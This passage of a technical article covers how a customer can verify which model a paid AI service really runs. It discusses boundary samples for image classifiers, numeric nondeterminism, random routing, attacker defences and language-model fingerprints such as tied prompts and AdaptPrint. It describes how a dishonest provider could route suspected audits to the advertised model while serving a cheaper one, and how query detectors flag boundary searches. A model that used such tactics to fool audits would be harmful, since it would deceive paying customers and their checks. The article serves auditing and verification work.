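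A tester who knows the processing can account for it when building the sample. Let $T(x)$ be the processed version of image $x$. The tester replaces $m(x)$ with $m(T(x))$ for each candidate $m$ and searches for an image on which the candidates disagree. Resizing and cropping usually produce weighted sums of the original pixels, so the tester can calculate the gradient through them. Rounding has no useful gradient because its output changes in steps. The tester can leave rounding out when choosing which direction to change the image in, but must include it when checking the labels. JPEG compression contains a rounding step that needs the same treatment. Schlögl and colleagues did not test this extension.

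When the processing is unknown, the tester can try several plausible versions and keep only samples that separate the candidates under every version. With two networks and five versions, this takes ten local queries per sample. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra avoided the problem in their experiment by processing each ImageNet picture once and confirming that every device received identical data. A customer can do the same only if the API accepts already processed images.

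### Small differences in arithmetic

Even when the network receives exactly the intended pixels, its scores can vary because different processors and software libraries add the numbers in a network in different orders. The order matters because computers round the result of each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ equals 1, but $10^8 + (-10^8 + 1)$ equals 0, because representable numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart and the inner sum rounds back to $-10^8$.

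A tester can use this variation to identify hardware, but it is a source of error when the candidates are different networks. In the 2021 example, one processor labelled the input "shirt" at 50.00011 percent and the other labelled it "coat" at 49.99996 percent, so their probabilities of "shirt" differed by at least $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

The search's ideal gap of $10^{-7}$ is less than twice the spacing between 32-bit numbers just above 0.5. The logits may be spaced more coarsely. Between 2 and 4, 32-bit numbers are $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, and two logits that differ by that amount already produce a gap of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Rounding one sum differently could reverse the order of the two logits.

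Ordinary images lie much farther from a decision boundary than the inputs used for identification. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) shows a picture that three processors all labelled "shirt" with about 98.7 percent confidence. Their confidence scores differed only in the eighth decimal place. The paper covers 75 platforms and attributes most of the variation on CPUs to differences in how they process several numbers at once, and most of the variation on GPUs to software that chooses a convolution algorithm while running. Sometimes a single platform gave different results for the same input.

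The load on the service can also affect the result. According to *DiFR* (2025), load affects the batch size, and the order of additions often depends on the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested Nvidia's standard matrix library at twelve batch sizes. At eleven of them, the result for a request differed from the result when the GPU processed that request alone. By contrast, in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), ten repeats at the same batch size on the same GPU model always gave identical results. Both studies used calculations from language models, but image networks also rely on matrix multiplication.

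These differences seldom change the label of an ordinary input. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, changing the batch size for text classifiers that used 32-bit numbers altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than $10^{-5}$. With bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, probabilities moved by as much as 56.7 percentage points.

The same study gives a condition that guarantees an unchanged label. Let $p_k$ and $p'_k$ be the probabilities of label $k$ in two settings. The label stays the same if the confidence gap in the first setting is greater than:

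$$\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

If one label's score falls by $10^{-5}$ and another's rises by the same amount, the gap between them changes by $2 \times 10^{-5}$. That is too small to flip the label of a sample with a gap of 0.01, but it can flip the label of a processor sample with a gap of $10^{-6}$. The largest bf16 change would exceed any possible gap, though most label changes in bf16 occurred where the gap was small.

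Storing numbers in 8 bits can make results either less or more reproducible. The service has to choose a scale for converting the network's internal values to 8-bit integers, and if it recalculates that scale for every batch, other customers' inputs can affect the retailer's answer. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, replacing the other texts in a batch of 256 changed about 3.7 percent of the labels from the most sensitive type of classifier, and using a fixed scale removed the effect.

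Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found the same benefit for image networks on Raspberry Pi computers. Switching the software library changed the 32-bit scores for all 1,000 test images but none of the labels. With 8-bit numbers and fixed scales, the scores were identical. They warn that this may not hold on Intel and AMD processors, where some 8-bit instructions cut off large intermediate sums.

A deliberate search can find inputs for which small differences change the label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, altered medical images by at most 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to find versions that a model classifies correctly on one GPU but incorrectly when several GPUs share the work. The search succeeded for 21 to 43 percent of images with two models, ResNet-18 and RCLIP. In one case, an abdominal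 CT scan was labelled correctly on one GPU but as a chest X-ray on two.

Those rates show that a sample's label in one set-up may not hold in another. They do not show how often a sample made to separate two networks would fail, because Wang and colleagues were looking for failures. The retailer can run each finished sample at several batch sizes and in several number formats, and discard those whose labels change. A provider can also remove the batch effect by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, though in *Same Text, Different Prediction* this made large batches take 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

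### A different model for each query

Some services hold several models and choose one for each request. Sanyal, Hung and colleagues built such a service with twelve image networks in *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023). The customer sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum response time, and the service picks at random from the networks that meet both.

One study examined attackers who copy a network by training another on its answers. The copy was 92 percent accurate when one network answered every query, but only 81 percent accurate when the answers came from a collection of networks. Mixed answers also make a fingerprint less reliable, because the tester compares them with each candidate as if one model had produced them all.

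Suppose a service sends each query at random, with equal probability, to A or H, two of the eight candidates in the earlier table. A and H disagree on four of the seven samples, so there are 16 equally likely sequences of answers, and only two match a candidate exactly. A tester who chooses the nearest candidate would name A in five cases and H in five, get a three-way tie in the other six, and never learn that two models are answering. Sending each sample several times and taking the majority answer hides the mixture even better when one model answers most of the queries.

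The individual answers are more informative. If the retailer repeatedly sends a sample that A and B label differently, and that is far from both models' decision boundaries, a single unaltered model should always return the same label. If a tenth of the queries go to B, 29 repeats give a 95 percent chance of seeing B's label at least once. The share of B's labels also estimates how often B answers, provided the service treats the test like ordinary traffic.

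The retailer should also specify the same accuracy and response time as for its normal photographs, because different requirements can lead to a different set of networks. Sanyal and colleagues varied these requirements to work out the accuracy and speed of all twelve networks in 411 queries, then set requirements that selected the one they wanted.

As a defence, Sanyal and colleagues added random noise to each customer's requirements before the service chose a network. This made the choice harder to control and reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy by up to 9.8 percent. However, some honest customers then received answers from networks that did not meet their requirements. The researchers considered the service acceptable if it met the requirements for more than 80 percent of queries.

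### Defences against attackers

A provider may also have defences that interfere with an audit, even if it has nothing to hide. One is randomised smoothing, which returns the most common label among noisy copies of the image. If the noise pushes 31 percent of the copies across a boundary, a vote among 100 copies will almost always return the original label. If the sample is so close to the boundary that half the copies cross it, either label is equally likely. Where the boundary curves, smoothing can also consistently change a sample's label. Classifying 100 copies takes about 100 times as much computation as classifying one, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

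A provider could instead refuse any input whose two leading labels have nearly equal probabilities. The tester then gets no label, which wastes the query but does not point to the wrong model. Customers would also be refused when their pictures are genuinely ambiguous, such as a garment that could be a shirt or a light coat. Maho and colleagues consider ordinary photographs less vulnerable to this defence than crafted inputs.

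Other systems look for patterns across queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes one that flags accounts sending many near-boundary inputs, and others that look for series of similar images, which attackers often produce when they search for a boundary through the API. A tester who builds samples locally sends far fewer queries, but could still trigger an alarm by repeating a sample or bisecting the API's boundary. The provider might then block the account before the test is finished.

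The provider has to store information about past queries and risks blocking honest customers. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet tests, an existing system called Blacklight had an average false-alarm rate of 42 percent at its default settings. Most of the false alarms came from camera footage, in which successive images look alike. The retailer's product photographs could cause the same problem if they share a background.

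Lee and colleagues reduced the rate to 6 percent by also checking whether the probabilities followed a pattern over time, as they tend to when each query depends on the last answer. The method detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

A dishonest provider could also send suspected tests to the advertised model, A, and ordinary traffic to a cheaper one. The test labels would then match A's perfectly, and correcting for random errors would not reveal the substitution. The provider would have to keep A running and pay for a way to recognise tests, and any ordinary photograph mistaken for a test would also go to the more expensive model.

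Samples with a high PSNR are harder to recognise, although Schlögl and colleagues did not claim to make theirs undetectable.

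## Does the method carry over to language models?

Suppose the retailer also pays for a language model to write product descriptions, and suspects that the provider has replaced it. A language model works as a classifier if the tester looks only at the first token of its reply. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a model chooses them from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000. It gives every token a logit, as an image classifier does for its labels, but divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, $T$, before applying softmax:

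$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1, a language model draws a token at random according to the probabilities it computes. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token, and at zero the model always returns that token. The first token of the output is then a class label, and the vocabulary is the set of classes.

A prompt on which two tokens tie for the highest logit lies on the model's decision boundary. Such a prompt can distinguish the model from a slightly altered copy, because almost any alteration breaks the tie. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines the boundary using whole replies and warns that computing it could be impossible in practice. Using only the first token of the reply avoids that problem.

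The tester cannot build a tied prompt, one whose top two tokens have equal logits, the way Schlögl and colleagues built images, because text has no equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. The tester can instead try many prompts and keep those that tie. Almost all exact ties occur because services round logits. In bf16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that batching can change the top token when two scores are close. A service may therefore answer the same tied prompt with different tokens at different times, even at temperature zero.

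### Why a tie reveals small changes

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used tied prompts to check whether the model behind an API had changed since an earlier date. They call these prompts "border inputs", the same term used for boundary samples in the graphics processor study.

They first worked out how easily the best possible test can detect a small change to the weights. Let $v_i$ be the rate at which the change moves the logit of token $i$. Their measure of sensitivity, a squared signal-to-noise ratio, is equivalent to:

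$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \big(\sum_i p_i v_i\big)^2\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If only two tokens are likely, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the formula becomes:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(v_1-v_2)^2}{T^2}$$

The table compares a tied prompt with one on which the top token leads by 0.2, taking $v_1 - v_2$ as 1.

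| Temperature | Sensitivity at a tie | Sensitivity with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.00002 |

At a tie, both tokens keep a probability of one half at every temperature, so dividing by $T^2$ makes the sensitivity grow without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, the second token's probability eventually shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the sensitivity falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tied tokens. The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the sensitivity, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 at a tie reduces it to a hundredth.

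The theorem excludes changes that move all the tied logits by the same amount, since these leave the tie in place. The researchers show that almost no direction of change does this. The result describes small changes and large numbers of samples, so experiments are needed to show how well a test with a few queries works.

### Searching for ties and comparing tokens

To find tied prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send very short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose three answers are not all the same. If a fraction $f$ of prompts tie evenly between two tokens, the expected number of queries per tied prompt found is $4/f$ with two tries each and $4/f - 2/3$ with three. At $f = 0.01$, the third try hardly changes the number, lowering it from 400 to 399.3. A fourth would raise it to about 456.

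The tester then samples each tied prompt many times, records which tokens appear, and later samples it again. A token that appears in only one of the two sets of samples indicates a change. An altered model typically returns only one of the two tied tokens, so the test would miss the change only if the original samples had also all been that token.

False alarms are more of a problem. When two tokens are evenly tied, an unchanged model returns the same token in all three samples a quarter of the time, and in all ten samples 0.2 percent of the time. Chauvin and colleagues took three samples per prompt but used five prompts, and averaged how far each token distribution had moved from the original. For an even two-way tie, this distance is the change in one token's share, which is 0.5 if all three answers agree and 0.17 if they split two to one. An unchanged model would average 0.5 over five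 such prompts about once in a thousand checks.

The researchers tested the method on nine open models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights, which they altered by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise. They found between 105 and 1,182 tied prompts among the 20,000 they tried on each model. They compared the method with two others that need only the service's text, and calculated what a year of hourly checks would cost at GPT-4.1's rates. Tied prompts reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20. The better of the other two methods, Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares longer samples of text, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 for $67. Tied prompts had an AUC of 0.87 even when the model had been fine-tuned for only one step. A method that reads the service's token probabilities did slightly better, but many services do not reveal them.

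### Ties on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model), covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one tie on 73 percent of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76 percent with 2,000. Including endpoints that answer only after some visible reasoning raised the share to 78 percent. Their test uses five ties, which they found on 66 to 69 percent of endpoints. The sample favoured each model's and each provider's cheapest endpoints and left out any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the shares may not hold for expensive models.

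Before this search, the team had monitored 53 endpoints from another list, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI confirmed one case in its changelog, which recorded that it now sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. Two more changes, in DeepSeek-V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time that Together AI redirected the same model. This is weak evidence because these are other companies. The remaining five have no outside confirmation, and nobody knows how many changes the test missed. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

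### Why detecting a change does not name the model

When a tie breaks, the retailer can tell that something has changed since the last check. The cause could be a new model, a quantised copy, a hidden instruction added to every prompt or different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues did not attempt the separate task of identifying the served model from a list, but they did measure whether prompts that tie at one endpoint also tie at another.

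The odds of a tie are the probability of a tie divided by the probability of no tie. The odds ratio compares the odds at a second endpoint for prompts that tie at the first with the odds for prompts that don't, and a ratio of 1 would mean no connection. The ratio was 2.40 for endpoints serving the same model through different providers and 1.07 for endpoints serving different models. If 2 percent of the prompts without a tie at the first endpoint tie at the second, then the share among prompts that do tie at the first would be 4.7 percent when both serve the same model and 2.1 percent when they serve different ones. Most ties would therefore disappear when the retailer changed provider, even if the model stayed the same. In the search for endpoints to monitor, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 60 ties in 780 queries at the provider Parasail and none in 15,000 at DeepSeek's own service.

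A list of model A's ties is therefore a poor way to recognise A elsewhere. With the shares above, the retailer would need about 530 prompts that tie on a trusted copy of A to tell A from another model with a 5 percent risk of either error. Finding these prompts would take roughly 80,000 queries to the trusted copy, and testing them on the unknown service would take about 1,600 more. These estimates are calculated from the odds ratios and the assumed 2 percent, and nobody has tried the procedure.

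Prompts should work better when the candidates give clearly highest probability to different tokens. These prompts correspond to the ordinary photographs that Maho and colleagues chose with their greedy rule, and they lie far enough from each model's boundary that small disturbances don't change the label. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) provides some evidence that such labels would be stable. When Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers at temperature zero, 90.4 percent of the combinations of model, question and language always produced the same answer within one provider. The share was 84.5 percent when he pooled providers, because some providers were consistent but gave different answers from others.

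The retailer could use clear-cut prompts to identify the model and tied prompts to detect later changes at the same endpoint. Nobody has tested that combination, or whether prompts chosen to fall between two language models' boundaries identify the models with fewer queries than ordinary questions.

### Recognising a model from its answers

Bruckner's main test uses temperature 1, where the answers vary and their frequencies identify the model. He asked in four languages for things like a random number, a colour or a coin flip. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

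To check a claimed identity, Bruckner compared two sets of answers and accepted the claim if their frequencies were close enough. With all 40 combinations of question and language, and a threshold that made the two error rates equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of false ones. With eight combinations, about 120 queries, both rates were 10.6 percent. These rates come from splitting one collection of answers in half. When the reference answers came from another provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Guessing only a model's family, based on the nearest other model, was correct 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

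*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) turns language models into classifiers by asking them multiple-choice questions. It deliberately avoids ties between answers, keeping questions on which the original model strongly prefers a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned relative of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with Qwen-2.5-7B 32 times, and an unrelated model agreed 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the relative agreed 39 times and the unrelated model 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It needs the original model's logits to select the questions, and it tests whether two models are related rather than identifying one from a list.

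Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, did name models from a list, using 27 candidates. Their method starts with the service's own reply. Another language model writes a question suited to the service's purpose, such as shopping advice, and the tester sends it to the service. The tester then compares the service with each candidate in three ways:

- The candidate answers the same question.
- The candidate continues the service's reply from three points part of the way through, and the tester compares each continuation with what the service wrote.
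- The candidate and the service both answer a follow-up question, with the first exchange as context.

Each comparison gives equal weight to similarity of meaning and to the proportion of short word sequences the two texts share. The candidate with the highest total is the method's answer.

Li and colleagues disguised 12 of the models with 18 system prompts, the hidden instructions a service adds to every conversation. Using three starting questions, they named the right model in 80.6 percent of the 216 cases, and it was among the top five in 92.1 percent. With a single starting question, they named the right model in 56.0 to 65.7 percent of cases. The three questions take six queries to the service and 15 to each candidate, or 405 across all candidates. The total cost averages about $0.044. Unlike boundary samples, the candidates' answers cannot be reused, because they depend on what the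 service wrote.

The best rival method scored 48.1 percent when its reference answers came from a single general system prompt. In another test, with 12 candidates and references collected under all the other system prompts, it scored 78.2 percent and AdaptPrint scored 87.0 percent. Much of AdaptPrint's original advantage therefore came from limiting the rival's references to one prompt.

AdaptPrint also had trouble with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long replies lowered its word-overlap score. If the service's reply and a candidate's reply each have 100 word sequences and share 40, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. If the candidate's reply has 300 sequences and shares 60, the overlap is only 60/340, or 0.18. Changing the score to the fraction of the service's sequences that also appear in the candidate's reply fixed most of the MiMo cases, but it cut accuracy over all models to 32.4 percent.

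Li and colleagues decline to name a model when the two best candidates' scores are too close, to allow for the possibility that the true model isn't on their list. They also tested two fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B under six sampling settings each, and correctly identified the original model in eight of the 12 trials. Like most of the image methods, AdaptPrint assumes that the same model answers every query.

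### A perfect result that did not last

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, August 2026), a small study, tested a way to recognise models of the same family without reading their replies, and showed that a fingerprint's first results can be misleading. The method uses the token counts that many services report for each prompt. Models that divide text in the same way should report matching counts, apart from a constant difference due to any hidden instructions.

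Chen sent 30 texts to both endpoints in a pair and calculated the difference between their token counts for each text. The score was the share of texts with the most common difference. If one endpoint reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and the other reports 15, 23 and 35, the differences are 3, 3 and 4, and the score is 2/3.

Chen divided 24 pairs into 12 for developing the test and 12 for a holdout. On the development pairs, the lowest score within a family was 0.789 and the highest between families was 0.533. He finalised the test with a threshold of 0.725, which classified all 12 development pairs correctly, before measuring the holdout. Only six holdout pairs gave enough data. The test correctly classified both pairs from different families but only two of the four from the same family, a sensitivity of 50 percent.

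With four pairs, the 95 percent interval for the sensitivity runs from 15 to 85 percent. The perfect development result was also weak evidence. A test that recognises only 61 percent of related pairs would still get six out of six about 5 percent of the time, and fitting the threshold to those pairs made a perfect score more likely. One of the failures involved nearly the same pair as a development success. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro had scored 0.789, while dated versions of the same two models scored 0.433. Chen's explanation is that models in the same family can divide or wrap text differently, so the test was measuring something narrower than its label.

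Chen recorded the six missing pairs as unmeasured because some services limited the number of requests and others left out the token counts. If he had treated missing data as a mismatch, four of the six would have counted as correct rejections without a valid comparison, and the other two as missed relatives.

Image fingerprints carry the same risk. The inputs Lukas and colleagues chose also worked less well on networks that were not used to select them. Li and colleagues compared several cut-offs for declining to name a model on the same tests and then recommended one, so their results do not show how it would perform on other services.

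A retailer testing a fingerprint should therefore hold out whole models, kinds of alteration and providers, because testing more images or prompts on the same ones would not reveal this kind of failure. It should fix the samples and the threshold before looking at the holdout, repeat the measurements on different days, and report how many services gave no usable answer. If the fingerprint fails and the retailer revises it, the old holdout becomes development data, and the retailer needs to test the new version on models it has not used for either version.
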